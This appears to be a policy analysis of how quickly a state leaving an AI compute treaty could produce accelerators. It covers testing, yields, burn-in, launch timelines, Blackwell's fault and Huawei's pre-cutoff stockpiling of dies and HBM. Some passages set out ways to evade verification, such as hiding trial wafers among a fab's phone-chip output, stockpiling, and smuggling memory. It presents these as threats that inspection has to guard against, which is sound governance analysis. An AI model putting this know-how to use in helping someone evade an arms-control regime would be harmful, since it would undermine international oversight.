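A state with logic dies, memory, substrates and a packaging line still has to test which of its parts work. This is fairly easy for phone processors, which are small, so most of them work. Each needs only 30 to 60 seconds on a tester, according to *The Chip Testing Bottleneck*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing. Wing puts the time for a Blackwell-class accelerator at well over 20 minutes.

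### From wafer probe to system-level test

Around 2000, chipmakers tested a high-performance chip on the wafer and again in its package. They have since added two more test stages, according to *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026), presented at a conference on chip testing.

| Stage | Main equipment | What it finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer probe | Tester, wafer prober, probe card | Dies, or parts of dies, that don't work |
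| Final test | Tester, handler, socket | Packaging faults, and chips that are too slow or draw too much power |
| Burn-in | Sockets with their own power and cooling | Weak chips that would fail early |
| System-level test | Boards similar to a server's | Faults that appear only with real software |

The tester is a cabinet about the size of a refrigerator. At wafer probe, it connects to the die through a probe card, which holds needles in a pattern that fits only one design. A handler moves finished packages in and out of a socket and keeps them at the right temperature. Companies differ on the order of the last two stages, burn-in and system-level test. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Semiconductors Require An Integrated Test Solution* puts burn-in first, and Israni puts it last.

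Chipmakers don't publish their test times, so Wing's 20 minutes is an outsider's estimate, and Wing applies it to a single die in one place and to the whole accelerator in another. Tom's Hardware's *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3X to 4X longer to test than Hopper* attributes that ratio to the chief executive of Advantest, the largest maker of testers, and adds that each unit goes through dozens of tests on different tools. Dividing Wing's 20 minutes by three to four suggests that an H100, which is a Hopper chip, takes five to seven minutes to test. The shorter test time is another reason for a newcomer to start with a one-die accelerator.

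Even 20 minutes isn't long for a cluster. Suppose each of the 125,000 packages in the middle case takes 20 minutes at final test, each of the 414,000 dies on its 6,900 wafers takes five minutes at wafer probe, and the testers run 80 percent of the time. To finish in three months, the state needs

**(125,000 × 20 + 414,000 × 5) / (60 × 0.80 × 24 × 90) ≈ 44 testers**

The five-minute figure is a guess, but doubling both times would still require fewer than 100 testers. Epoch AI's accounts put wafer test and cutting at one to four weeks, so most of that time is probably spent waiting.

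### Why large dies fail more often

Each extra square millimeter of a die is another place for a dust particle or a printing error. If defects land at random, the share of dies with none is

**Y = exp(−A × D)**

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area.

Epoch AI works through an example with Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of these chips work, then D is 0.0026 per square millimeter, or one defect in every 384 square millimeters. An accelerator die of 800 square millimeters would have two defects on average, and the share with none would be

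**exp(−800 × 0.0026) ≈ 0.12**

A wafer also holds far fewer of the larger dies. Epoch AI calculates that the same fab would produce about 30 times as many good phone chips as good accelerator dies.

The table applies the formula to other phone yields. Its last column gives the number of wafers needed to produce the middle case's 250,000 good dies, at sixty dies per wafer.

| Yield at 137 mm² (phone) | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² | Wafers for the first cluster |
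| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 5,600 |
| 90% | 74% | 54% | 7,700 |
| 80% | 52% | 27% | 15,300 |
| 70% | 35% | 12% | 33,400 |

A fab could therefore make phone chips for years with a defect density that would ruin most accelerator dies. Small differences in phone chip yield also become large differences in accelerator yield when a fab switches. Epoch AI considers a yield of 60 percent most likely for the B200's dies, which corresponds to a phone chip yield of about 92 percent. Fabs keep their yields secret, and the 70 percent in the example is an assumption. Inspectors who knew a declared fab's phone chip yield could estimate its output after withdrawal much better.

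The formula usually underestimates the yield of large dies because real defects tend to cluster. Several defects on one die ruin only that die and leave others clean. Engineers often correct for this with Y = (1 + AD/α)^−α, where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 2, a typical value, a 70 percent yield for the phone chip implies a 22 percent yield for the large die.

A designer can also make the dies smaller. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, since Huawei expected to depend more on SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker with a less mature process. At the defect density in the example, the change would raise the die yield from 18 to 35 percent. Smaller dies give each package less computing power, so the state would need more packages or more dies in each one.

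Yield in even the worst row is no lower than in the earlier case where one die in ten worked, so it wouldn't delay the first cluster for long. At 30,000 wafers a month, the fab would still produce about 224,000 good dies, enough to fill 8,000 packaging wafers. Few states would have a packaging line that large in the first year, so logic yield would matter mainly later in a sustained buildup.

### Spare units and binning

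Most of an accelerator die is repeated parts, so a defect often ruins one part and leaves the rest working. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 144 processor blocks on the full die but only 132 in the main server version, so a die with up to 12 bad blocks can still become an H100. The die also has connections for six HBM stacks, and the product uses five.

Suppose the blocks cover half of the die and a defect anywhere else is fatal. Only half of the area then counts in the yield formula, since a die would almost never have more than 12 bad blocks. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the usable share rises from 12 percent to

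**exp(−400 × 0.0026) ≈ 0.35**

The first cluster would need about 11,800 wafers instead of 33,400. If spares covered three-quarters of the die, the yield would be 59 percent. Nvidia doesn't publish how much of the die its spares protect or how many dies it recovers this way. A reported yield of 60 percent could come from a process with few defects and little recovery, or from one with many more defects and a lot of recovery.

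About 8 percent of the H100's blocks are set aside as spares, so that share goes unused even on perfect dies. Nvidia also sells a plug-in card version of the chip with only 114 blocks in use. Accepting chips with that few working blocks would save few additional dies in this example, because nearly all the remaining losses are in the parts without spares. It would help more with chips that are too slow or draw too much power. During training, fast accelerators often have to wait for slow ones, so the state would want to group chips of similar speed.

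The designer has to include the spares before anyone makes the masks. A state that reused a proven accelerator design would get the spares with it, while a hurried new design might have fewer.

### Ten parts in one package

A B200 works only if both of its logic dies and all eight of its HBM stacks do. Ignoring damage during assembly, the yield of the package is

**Y = (die yield)² × (stack yield)⁸**

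If 60 percent of the dies and 95 percent of the stacks work, and the state assembles them without testing, 24 percent of its packages will work. If testing raises both shares to 99 percent, 90 percent of the packages will work.

| | Untested parts | Tested parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working packages | 24% | 90% |
| Packages started for 100,000 accelerators | 419,000 | 111,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 3,350,000 | 885,000 |

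Testing before assembly therefore saves almost 2.5 million HBM stacks. Without it, at a die yield of 12 percent, fewer than two packages in a hundred would even have two good dies. Israni adds optical connections to a similar calculation. If yield is 80 percent for the compute die, 95 percent for each of eight stacks and 60 percent for the optical parts, fewer than a third of the packages work, and each failure wastes a module worth $20,000 to $40,000.

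For the same reason, memory makers test every DRAM die before stacking it and then test the whole stack. Wing estimates that this testing takes about twice as long for HBM3E as for the older HBM2E.

Skipping wafer probe would save a state a few weeks at most, and it would waste memory and packaging capacity, the two things the state is most likely to lack, on bad logic dies. The state can spare the logic dies themselves. Even with probing, some bad dies will reach the packaging line, partly because the fine probe needles can't carry the current that a die draws at full load.

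### Burn-in

Some chips pass every test but have a weak spot, such as a wire that is too thin in one place, and fail within weeks. Heat speeds up many of these failures. Engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius relation, which originally described the speed of chemical reactions:

**AF = exp[ (Eₐ / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_burn-in) ]**

- AF is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of burn-in replaces.
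- Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly a type of failure responds to heat. A common assumption is 0.7 electronvolts.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.
- T_use and T_burn-in are the chip's temperatures in kelvins.

For a chip that normally runs at 70°C (343 K) and goes through burn-in at 125°C (398 K), the factor is

**exp[ (0.7 / 0.0000862) × (1/343 − 1/398) ] ≈ 26**

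so 24 hours of burn-in replace 26 days of use. The answer depends heavily on the type of defect. With an activation energy of 0.5, the same 24 hours replace only 10 days, and with 0.9 they replace 67. Raising the voltage adds further acceleration, by an amount that chipmakers seldom disclose.

Large accelerators are hard to burn in because they produce so much heat themselves. A hotter chip leaks more current, which heats it further and can destroy it. Lowering the burn-in temperature to 105°C is safer but cuts the factor to 9, so burn-in takes almost three times as long. Israni says tests of newer chips may also have to run longer because engineers can't stress them as hard.

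Burning in dies before packaging would protect the memory, but the equipment's power limit makes it slow. In Israni's example, a wafer carries 80 compute dies that each draw 350 watts during a two-hour burn-in. Together they would draw 28 kilowatts, but current equipment can handle only about 3.5 kilowatts. The operator therefore has to run ten dies at a time, and the whole wafer takes 16 hours. For packages of 600 to 2,000 watts with HBM, Israni considers system-level testing the best option and package-level burn-in only partly realistic.

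### Leaving burn-in out

A government in a hurry would be tempted to skip burn-in. It takes only hours or days per chip, so most of the time saved would come from not having to obtain the equipment. Burning in 125,000 packages for 24 hours each within three months takes about 1,700 sockets, each with a kilowatt of power and cooling. A state with 500 sockets would need ten months. If each package were burned in for only two hours, 145 sockets would be enough to finish in three months. Any burn-in equipment the fab already has would be of little use, because it would be built for phone chips, which draw perhaps 10 watts each.

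The weak chips would then fail in the cluster. Manufacturers keep early failure rates secret, so the damage is hard to estimate. If 1 percent of 100,000 accelerators failed in the first month, the cluster would lose one every 43 minutes, and each loss could interrupt a training run. At 0.1 percent, it would lose one about every seven hours.

The state could instead burn in its accelerators in the racks, by running heavy test jobs and replacing the ones that fail. At normal temperatures this takes 26 days to match 24 hours of factory burn-in, but engineers need time for trial jobs anyway. Running the accelerators in their servers would also serve as a system-level test. The state would lose little extra memory, because factory burn-in after packaging also finds weak dies only once the memory is attached. If 1 percent of the packages failed, they would contain 8,000 memory stacks, less than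 1 percent of the cluster's supply.

Yu (2026), in *Three new effective ways for AI Chip testing*, says that to save expensive factory space, some manufacturers already leave out tests and replace real burn-in with a "virtual" version that may reject good chips. Yu, who works for the equipment maker Semics, advises them not to rush burn-in. Commercial customers have good reason to demand careful burn-in, since they want chips that run for years with very few failures. For a first cluster, skipping factory burn-in looks like a reasonable risk if the equipment would take months to get, but skipping wafer probe does not.

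### Testers, probe cards and test floors

Wing considers testing a structural bottleneck, limited by capacity rather than demand. The sales figures don't fit this very well. Advantest (2026) estimates that the market for testers of logic chips grew about 68 percent in 2025, to $6.9 billion, which suggests that the industry can expand quickly. In October 2025, the company said it had nearly tripled its capacity over the past few years and kept its lead times at the standard length (Advantest's *FY2025 Q2 (Three months ended September 30, 2025) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2025)). However, Advantest has an interest in reassuring customers, and an investment firm like Wing has an interest in finding bottlenecks.

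Mochizuki's *Advantest rushes to boost AI chip tester capacity to meet demand* reports that Advantest could make 3,000 logic testers a year in July 2025 and aimed for at least 5,000 by March 2027. The company later set a target of 10,000 for the end of 2028 or early 2029, then moved that date forward. Quartr's *Advantest Q2 2027 (Q&A) earnings summary* (2026) reports that the company has discussed 20,000 internally. At 5,000 a year, Advantest would make the 44 testers for a first cluster in about three days.

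Advantest plans its tester capacity for accelerators around the growth of advanced packaging, and says it never wants to be the "critical path" for its customers (*Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026)). If it succeeds, packaging will run short before testers do. But it must decide on expansions a couple of years ahead, and its testers contain a lot of memory, which was scarce in 2026, according to its *FY2025 (Period ended March 31, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026).

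Other governments could also cut off the supply of testers. Wing estimates that Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne together have more than 90 percent of the market, and that Chinese testers for the most advanced chips are generations behind.

A state with a fab that makes phone chips may already own enough testers for AI chips. A fab finishing 30,000 wafers a month, with about 450 phone chips on each, would need almost 300 testers to give every chip one 45-second test, or about 75 if each machine tested four chips at once. Advantest says customers can configure its main tester for different kinds of chips. The state would still need stronger power supplies, liquid-cooled handlers and new sockets. If contractors abroad test its phone chips, it might have few testers of its own.

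Demand for such contractors was high in 2026. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes shortages at TSMC pushing work to outside packaging and testing companies. DIGITIMES reports record revenue at KYEC, a Taiwanese test house. That revenue shows that test floors were busy, but not how long customers waited for a place.

Probe cards were harder to get than testers. In March 2026, the Taiwanese supplier MPI had lead times of up to six months (Wang, *MPI probe card lead times stretch to 6 months*). TrendForce's *Probe Card Tech Upgrade & Market Reshaped by AI Packaging-Part 2* (2026) describes capacity bottlenecks throughout the supply chain. Cards for phone chips won't fit an accelerator die. The state also needs spares, because high currents can burn out the needles. If it ordered cards when the first wafers entered the fab, about three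 months before clock zero, and they took six months to arrive, testing of those wafers would be delayed by about three months.

The tester also needs a program written for the chip, which Wing says takes 6 to 18 months of engineering. Some of this work can happen before the first wafers arrive, but Advantest reports that customers often don't know how much testing a chip needs until they have measured finished samples. A state that kept making accelerators under the treaty would already have the programs and cards. After a long ban, a state that started work on the programs and cards at clock zero could have them in month six at the earliest, two months before packaging machines ordered the same day could arrive.

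If the full test program took longer, the state could begin with a short one that checks only the main functions. Testing is therefore more likely to reduce the number of usable chips than to delay the first cluster. If 5 percent of the dies that passed testing were bad, about 10 percent of two-die packages would fail. A packaging line that needed three months for the first cluster could replace the failed packages in about ten days, if the state had enough memory.

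## What commercial launches show about the time from first silicon to volume

Testing can also reveal a fault in the design itself. Correcting it can take months, because the fab needs new masks and then must make new wafers. Commercial launches are the best evidence of how long a new accelerator takes to go from first wafers to large shipments, and of how much time a correction adds.

### Six milestones

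An accelerator passes six milestones on its way to a cluster:

- Tape-out: the designer sends the finished layout to the fab, and a mask shop turns it into masks.
- First silicon: the first wafers of the design leave the fab, and engineers check whether the chips work.
- Samples: customers receive packaged chips or boards to try with their own servers and software.
- Volume production: the fab starts making wafers in commercial quantities.
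- First shipment: accelerators meant for real work, not for trials, go to a customer.
- First large cluster: 100,000 accelerators work together.

For a new design, the clock starts at first silicon. If the fab has made the chip before, its first wafers after the state withdraws can already be volume production.

Companies use "production" loosely. In May 2024, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Blackwell was "in full production," according to Fortune (2024). Three months later, Nvidia (2024) scheduled the start of Blackwell's production ramp for the quarter beginning in late October. On the August earnings call, chief executive Jensen Huang clarified that he meant shipping the chips in that quarter, not starting to make them (Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024)). Similarly, Nvidia announced in the headline of a mid-2026 release that Rubin, Blackwell's successor, was entering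 full production, but wrote in the text that the first production shipments would come in the fall. Both statements can be true, because a chip that spends three months in the fab and 10 weeks in later steps is in production for more than five months before anyone receives it.

### Eight launches

The table converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which end about a month after calendar quarters, into the nearest calendar months. A dash marks a missing date. Tape-out has no column because companies rarely say when it happened.

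| Accelerator | Announced | First silicon | Samples | Described as in volume production | First shipment or general cloud release | 100,000 in one cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | Mar 2022 | – | – | Sep 2022 | Oct 2022 | Sep 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | Nov 2023 | – | Feb–Apr 2024 | – | May–Jul 2024 | – |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Mar 2024 | – | May–Jul 2024 | May 2024 | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | – |
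| Nvidia Rubin | Jan 2026 | By Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Mid-2026 | Aug–Oct 2026 | – |
| AMD MI300X | Jun 2023 | – | Jul–Sep 2023 | – | Oct–Dec 2023 | – |
| Google Trillium (TPU) | May 2024 | – | – | – | Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Nov 2023 | – | – | – | Dec 2024 | By Oct 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Sep 2025 | – | – | Jan–Mar 2026 | – | – |

Rubin has the fullest record. Nvidia had received Rubin silicon by the time it reported its results in November 2025 (The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*). It launched the platform on January 5, 2026 (Nvidia 2026) and sent customers the first samples in late February (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*). Around May, it planned to begin shipping in the third quarter and ramp up volume in the fourth (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms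 Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*). On November 17, Nvidia confirmed in its results for the quarter ended October 25 that Rubin racks had shipped.

Volume came quickly once shipments began. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If Nvidia's revenue was about $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rack, that would be 400,000 accelerators, enough for four first clusters of 100,000 each. Brokers quoted in CFi.CN's *英伟达Q3破千亿创纪录 Vera Rubin驱动下季再冲1300亿* (2026) call Rubin's ramp the fastest in Nvidia's history.

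The next table gives the length of each interval, using the middle of the period where the launch table gives only a quarter.

| Interval | Launches with both dates | Range, months | Median, months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement to first shipment | 7 | 5–12 | 7 |
| First silicon to samples | 1 | At least 3 | – |
| Samples to first shipment | 4 | 3–6.5 | 4.5 |
| First silicon to first shipment | 1 | At least 9.5 | – |
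| First shipment to 100,000 in one cluster | 3 | 0–23 | 11 |

These samples are small, and the start and end dates are each uncertain by a quarter, which is as long as some of the intervals. The two intervals that matter most for a new design both start at first silicon and are based only on Rubin. They are minimums, because Rubin's first silicon may have arrived well before November.

The time from first shipment to a working cluster depends more on money, demand and buildings than on the chip. The H100 took 23 months to go from first shipment to a cluster of 100,000 because few customers wanted one that large in 2022, and xAI, which built one, didn't exist until 2023. Google was its own customer, and by the time it opened Trillium to all cloud users, it had already trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium chips and connected more than 100,000 of them to one network. A withdrawing state would also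 be its own customer, so it could have a cluster soon after the first chips shipped if the building was ready.

The state could also train AI models on its sample chips. Between August and October 2024, before Blackwell's production shipments began, Nvidia sent customers 13,000 sample accelerators. Linked together, they could have exceeded the 10^24-operation training limit in MIRI's draft agreement after about ten hours. Other governments could miss the first prohibited training run if they waited for volume production before reacting.

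### Blackwell's design fault

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024. In May, Huang expected production shipments to start in the fiscal second quarter, which ended in late July, and ramp up in the third. He expected customers to have data centers running in the fourth, according to I/O Fund's *Nvidia Q1 Earnings*. But Nvidia shipped only samples in the second quarter.

TSMC's engineers found the fault that summer while preparing for mass production. The Information, quoted in the forum thread *Why the Blackwell delay?*, traced it to a piece of silicon that connects Blackwell's two logic dies. The fault lowered the yield, so Nvidia had to adjust the design and make another test run at TSMC. Machines that TSMC had set aside for Blackwell stood idle, and server makers had to wait for new samples before finishing their rack designs.

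Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, give a more technical account. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging. The silicon bridges between its two logic dies carry 10 terabytes a second and need very accurate placement. Embedding them in organic material also makes the package more likely to warp when heated. Patel and colleagues relay rumors that Nvidia was redesigning the bridges, along with the logic die's top few wiring layers and solder bumps.

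Taiwanese industry sources quoted by TrendForce said the problem was in the chip's metal layers and that TSMC had solved it by July without a new tape-out. On August 28, Nvidia announced that it had changed a mask for the logic die to improve yield. Huang said the change was complete and had not affected the chip's functions. Both accounts can be true if "no new tape-out" means that most of the masks stayed the same, but Nvidia hasn't published the details. In October, Huang said the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault" and that the chips had worked despite the low yield (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee (2024), in *Nvidia’s design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*).

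The length of the delay depends on which plan one starts from.

| Milestone | Earlier plan | Later date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First production shipments | May–Jul 2024 | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 6 months |
| Mass production at TSMC | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | 3 months |
| First racks of 72 accelerators | Early Nov 2024 | Early Dec 2024 | 1 month |

The first row compares Huang's plan in May with Nvidia's later schedule, and the second comes from The Information. The third comes from Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, which reports that the racks had at one point slipped to January. Nvidia could also claim that there was no delay, because it had announced shipments for the second half of the year (Fortune (2024)). Three months is the best estimate of the delay from the fault itself, since Huang's May plan may have been too optimistic from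 the start. The new racks had separate problems, which make the later dates harder to interpret.

Even three months is quick, because a new wafer needs about 23 weeks to go through the fab, testing and packaging, and only about 14 weeks passed between the August announcement and early December. Nvidia may have started corrected wafers by late June, before the delay became public. TSMC may also have had unfinished wafers on hand. A fab builds the transistors before the wiring, so it can hold partly built wafers and finish them with new masks if only the top layers change. The first shipments may have included working chips from the faulty version.

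A government in a hurry would probably have used those chips from the start. Nvidia had commercial reasons to stop and fix the yield. Its provisions for unusable inventory came to $908 million in the quarter, which Game Industry Library links to low-yielding Blackwell material. For a state, the damage would depend on which parts were defective. Bad logic dies found at wafer test would waste wafers, which the state has in abundance. Bad bridges would ruin finished packages along with their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is probably in limited supply.

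Patel and colleagues observe that the fault reduced Nvidia's output more than it delayed it. TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity and had to convert CoWoS-S lines while building new ones. Nvidia planned a fallback chip with one logic die and four HBM stacks that older packaging lines could handle, and it expected to ship more Hopper accelerators in the meantime. A state that prepared a simpler design alongside its main one could limit its losses in the same way.

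### A smoother launch

Nvidia's H200 came out during the same months without visible trouble. Nvidia sent out samples in the quarter that ended in April 2024 and planned to start shipping the chip the next quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q1 shines, splits stock 10-for-1 amid data center boom*. Shipments began on schedule. By August 28, four to seven months after the first samples, customers could rent H200 systems from the cloud company CoreWeave (Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024)).

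The H200 is an H100 with newer memory, which gives it over 40 percent more memory bandwidth. The logic die, the CoWoS-S packaging and most of the server design had been in use for well over a year. Blackwell used a new packaging method, and Huang said in HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* that Nvidia had to design seven kinds of chip from scratch and bring them all into production at the same time. Two launches aren't enough to show how much each difference mattered, but a state that wanted accelerators quickly would do well to change as little as possible.

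### Why commercial dates can mislead

Companies choose which dates to publish. They announce chips early to keep customers from buying a rival's product, so the seven months from announcement to shipment show little about engineering. They rarely publish the date of first silicon, which would reveal how long they spent fixing the chip. Nvidia mentioned Rubin silicon to reassure investors that the chip was on schedule, whereas a designer with a broken chip would be more likely to stay silent.

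The statistics exclude cancelled products. Patel and colleagues describe a 64-accelerator version of the Blackwell rack that they believe Nvidia abandoned because the company could not cool it with air. Every launch in the table also comes from a company that had designed AI chips before. The intervals therefore probably understate how long a state with little experience would take.

Other effects make them too long. Strong sales of Hopper in 2024 and Blackwell in 2026 gave Nvidia less reason to rush out their successors. Nvidia aims for a new generation every year, and a chip that is ready early may wait for its launch date or for customers to finish their data centers. Chip companies also compete for fab capacity, whereas a state that owned its fab could give its accelerator priority. Chen reports that Amazon's chip unit received more of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity in 2026 as it expanded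 its tape-outs, while Nvidia and Apple still took most of the advanced supply.

Customers spend much of the 4.5 months from samples to shipment testing the chip in many different products. Server makers showed around 100 Blackwell-based systems in mid-2024. A state needs only one server design and can accept faults that a cloud company would not, so it could probably shorten this interval considerably. It could do less to shorten the time wafers spend in the fab.

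### Three kinds of design

How much of this applies to a withdrawing state depends on where it gets its accelerator design. The estimates below assume that packaging, memory and test equipment are ready.

| Design | Work before clock zero | First usable accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proven design, same fab | Find or remake the masks, restart the process | About month 2.5 |
| Proven design, different process | New layout and masks | Month 2.5 if the first wafers work, 5.5–10 after one correction |
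| New design | Complete design, new layout and masks | Same range, but with corrections more likely |

#### Restarting a proven design in the same fab

If the fab made the accelerator before the agreement took effect, or kept making a few under monitoring, the state can go straight to volume production, and the intervals that begin with first silicon or samples don't apply. The first accelerators need only the usual 10 weeks or so of testing, packaging and assembly. The nearest commercial example is the H200, which combined an existing chip with new memory, although the state could keep the old memory as well.

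After a long ban, the masks might be gone, and a fab that has spent years improving its process for phone chips may no longer run the version the accelerator needs. The state would then have to restore the old settings or adapt the accelerator's design to the current process.

#### Moving a proven design to another process

A state might own a good chip design that a foreign fab used to make. Moving it to another process lets engineers keep the chip's logic, but they have to draw a new layout and check its timing again because each process has its own rules for the size and spacing of transistors and wires. Circuits that send signals off the chip, including those that connect to the HBM, often need redesigning. The software and much of the server design carry over.

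The new layout needs its own tape-out and first silicon, and its first wafers may reveal faults that the old version did not have. Both Rubin intervals that start at first silicon therefore apply, though the state could skip most of the customer trials.

A clean commercial example is hard to find. In November 2025, Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's plant in Arizona, but TSMC was using its own process at a second site. Huawei made a bigger change with the Ascend 950, which has smaller dies and relies more on SMIC. Epoch AI puts mass production of the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, but without a date for its first silicon, the launch doesn't show how long the change took.

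#### Starting a new design

A new accelerator needs the same steps after first silicon, and designing it beforehand usually takes years. Patel and colleagues describe Nvidia as moving at breakneck speed when it tried to ship a new server rack within six months of starting the design, and a rack is much easier to change than a chip.

The state could do this work before it left the treaty, because design takes engineers and computers but no fab. It could even test the result by hiding a few dozen trial wafers among the tens of thousands that a phone chip fab makes each month. If that worked, the state would leave the treaty with a proven design. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check masks and trial wafers as well as the fab's regular output.

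#### What a correction would cost

The later dates in the table assume that engineers take a month to find the cause of a fault and the mask shop takes another month to make corrected masks. If the fault is in the top wiring layers and the fab has held back unfinished wafers, it might finish them in a month. Turning the corrected wafers into accelerators takes another 10 weeks, which brings the total to about 5.5 months. A fault in the transistors requires new wafers, which spend three months in the fab, so the total rises to 7.5 months. If such a fault shows up only in finished packages, 10 weeks after clock zero, the corrected accelerators arrive around month 10.

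To reach the early date, the state has to start its volume wafers before it knows whether the design works. Companies sometimes take this risk. If the design failed, the state would lose only about a week of a large fab's output, which is all the first cluster needs, and could try again. It could also start wafers for two designs and keep the one that worked.

A state without packaging lines would have time to test and revise its logic die at least once, because packaging machines ordered at clock zero would not produce an accelerator until about month 10. But it could not check everything in advance. Blackwell's fault involved the connection between dies, and TSMC found it only while preparing to package the chip in volume. A state could find a similar fault just as its new packaging line started working, and correcting it would then add months to the wait for machines.

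## What Huawei's experience shows about stockpiling before a cutoff

A state that would otherwise wait ten months for packaging machines, or more than a year for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), could stockpile parts before it leaves the treaty. Huawei did this on a large scale before US export controls closed off its foreign suppliers. The case is close to a natural experiment because another government chose the cutoff dates and analysts have since estimated what Huawei stored, how fast it used the parts and what it could build afterward. But the experiment isn't clean, because Huawei had made accelerators for years and could still buy many other inputs abroad.

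### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Huawei's Ascend 910B has one large logic die, and the 910C has two. US rules bar TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, but in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometer wafers through another company, according to Epoch AI. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies. If the $500 million paid for all of them, each die cost about $170.

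Huawei's suppliers bought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more openly. On December 2, 2024, the US government announced limits on HBM sales to China, with full compliance required by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month. In total, Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, and other sellers and routes brought China's supply to about 13 million. Samsung had failed to win over Western accelerator makers, so it had a strong reason to sell to any buyer. Buyers also had more than a month's warning, because US officials and the press had signaled the restrictions long before the announcement.

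A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in eight 16-gigabyte stacks. If 80 percent of packages work, making 100,000 working accelerators takes a million stacks. Samsung's shipments in that month would have supplied seven first clusters. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, those shipments would have cost about $1.7 billion.

The supplies of dies and memory also roughly matched at first. Both chips need four memory stacks per die, so 2.9 million dies needed 11.6 million stacks, and China had 13 million. The supplies stopped matching as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC added dies of its own.

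SMIC is the closest real example of a repurposed fab, since it makes both phone processors and Ascend dies for Huawei. Patel and colleagues expected it to have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and estimated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. SMIC had favored phone chips because their small dies made better business sense. Huawei could give up some of them without much harm to the country, because other Chinese phone makers buy their processors from TSMC. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but they expected at most 300,000 with only Chinese memory.

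### How long the memory lasted

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the memory was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei:

**13,000,000 × 0.80 × 16 GB = 166.4 million GB**

In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, they used up

**(300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) / 0.80 = 121.6 million GB**

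The remaining 44.8 million gigabytes were enough for

**44,800,000 × 0.80 / 128 = 280,000**

more 910Cs. This is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so it could easily be wrong. If Huawei got 70 percent of the stacks, or if only 70 percent of packages worked, the stock would have covered just 150,000 chips. Raising either figure to 90 percent gives 410,000.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. They thought that the memory maker CXMT would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's 2026 report has a similar number of chips with Chinese HBM but a much higher total:

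| Memory for Huawei's 2026 accelerators | Chip | Estimated number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock left from 2024 | 910C | 280,000 |
| Stock that smuggled memory had saved in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |
| Slower memory, not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The two estimates for Chinese HBM differ by more than their chip counts do. Epoch AI assumes 96 gigabytes for each 950DT, so its 240,000 chips contain 28 to 40 percent less memory than the 910Cs in the earlier forecast. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of CXMT's output goes to other chip designers.

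The total is also uncertain. It matches the shipments Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal, but the figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative. The estimate takes unusually high revenue at two distributors and converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged more, the same revenue would represent fewer chips.

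Even so, the forecast based on Chinese HBM alone looks far too low for Huawei's total output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents, about four times the computing power of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues had warned that smuggling could raise the number. But they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei planned to use such memory in half of its chips. An estimate of a withdrawing state's output could also be too low if it counted only the parts the state would prefer to use.

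Shipments can also overstate production. According to a news report on ComSoc Techblog, Huawei's internal projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in its inventory. An observer who inferred monthly production from those shipments would have overestimated the output Huawei could sustain once the stock was gone.

### The 950PR, an accelerator without HBM

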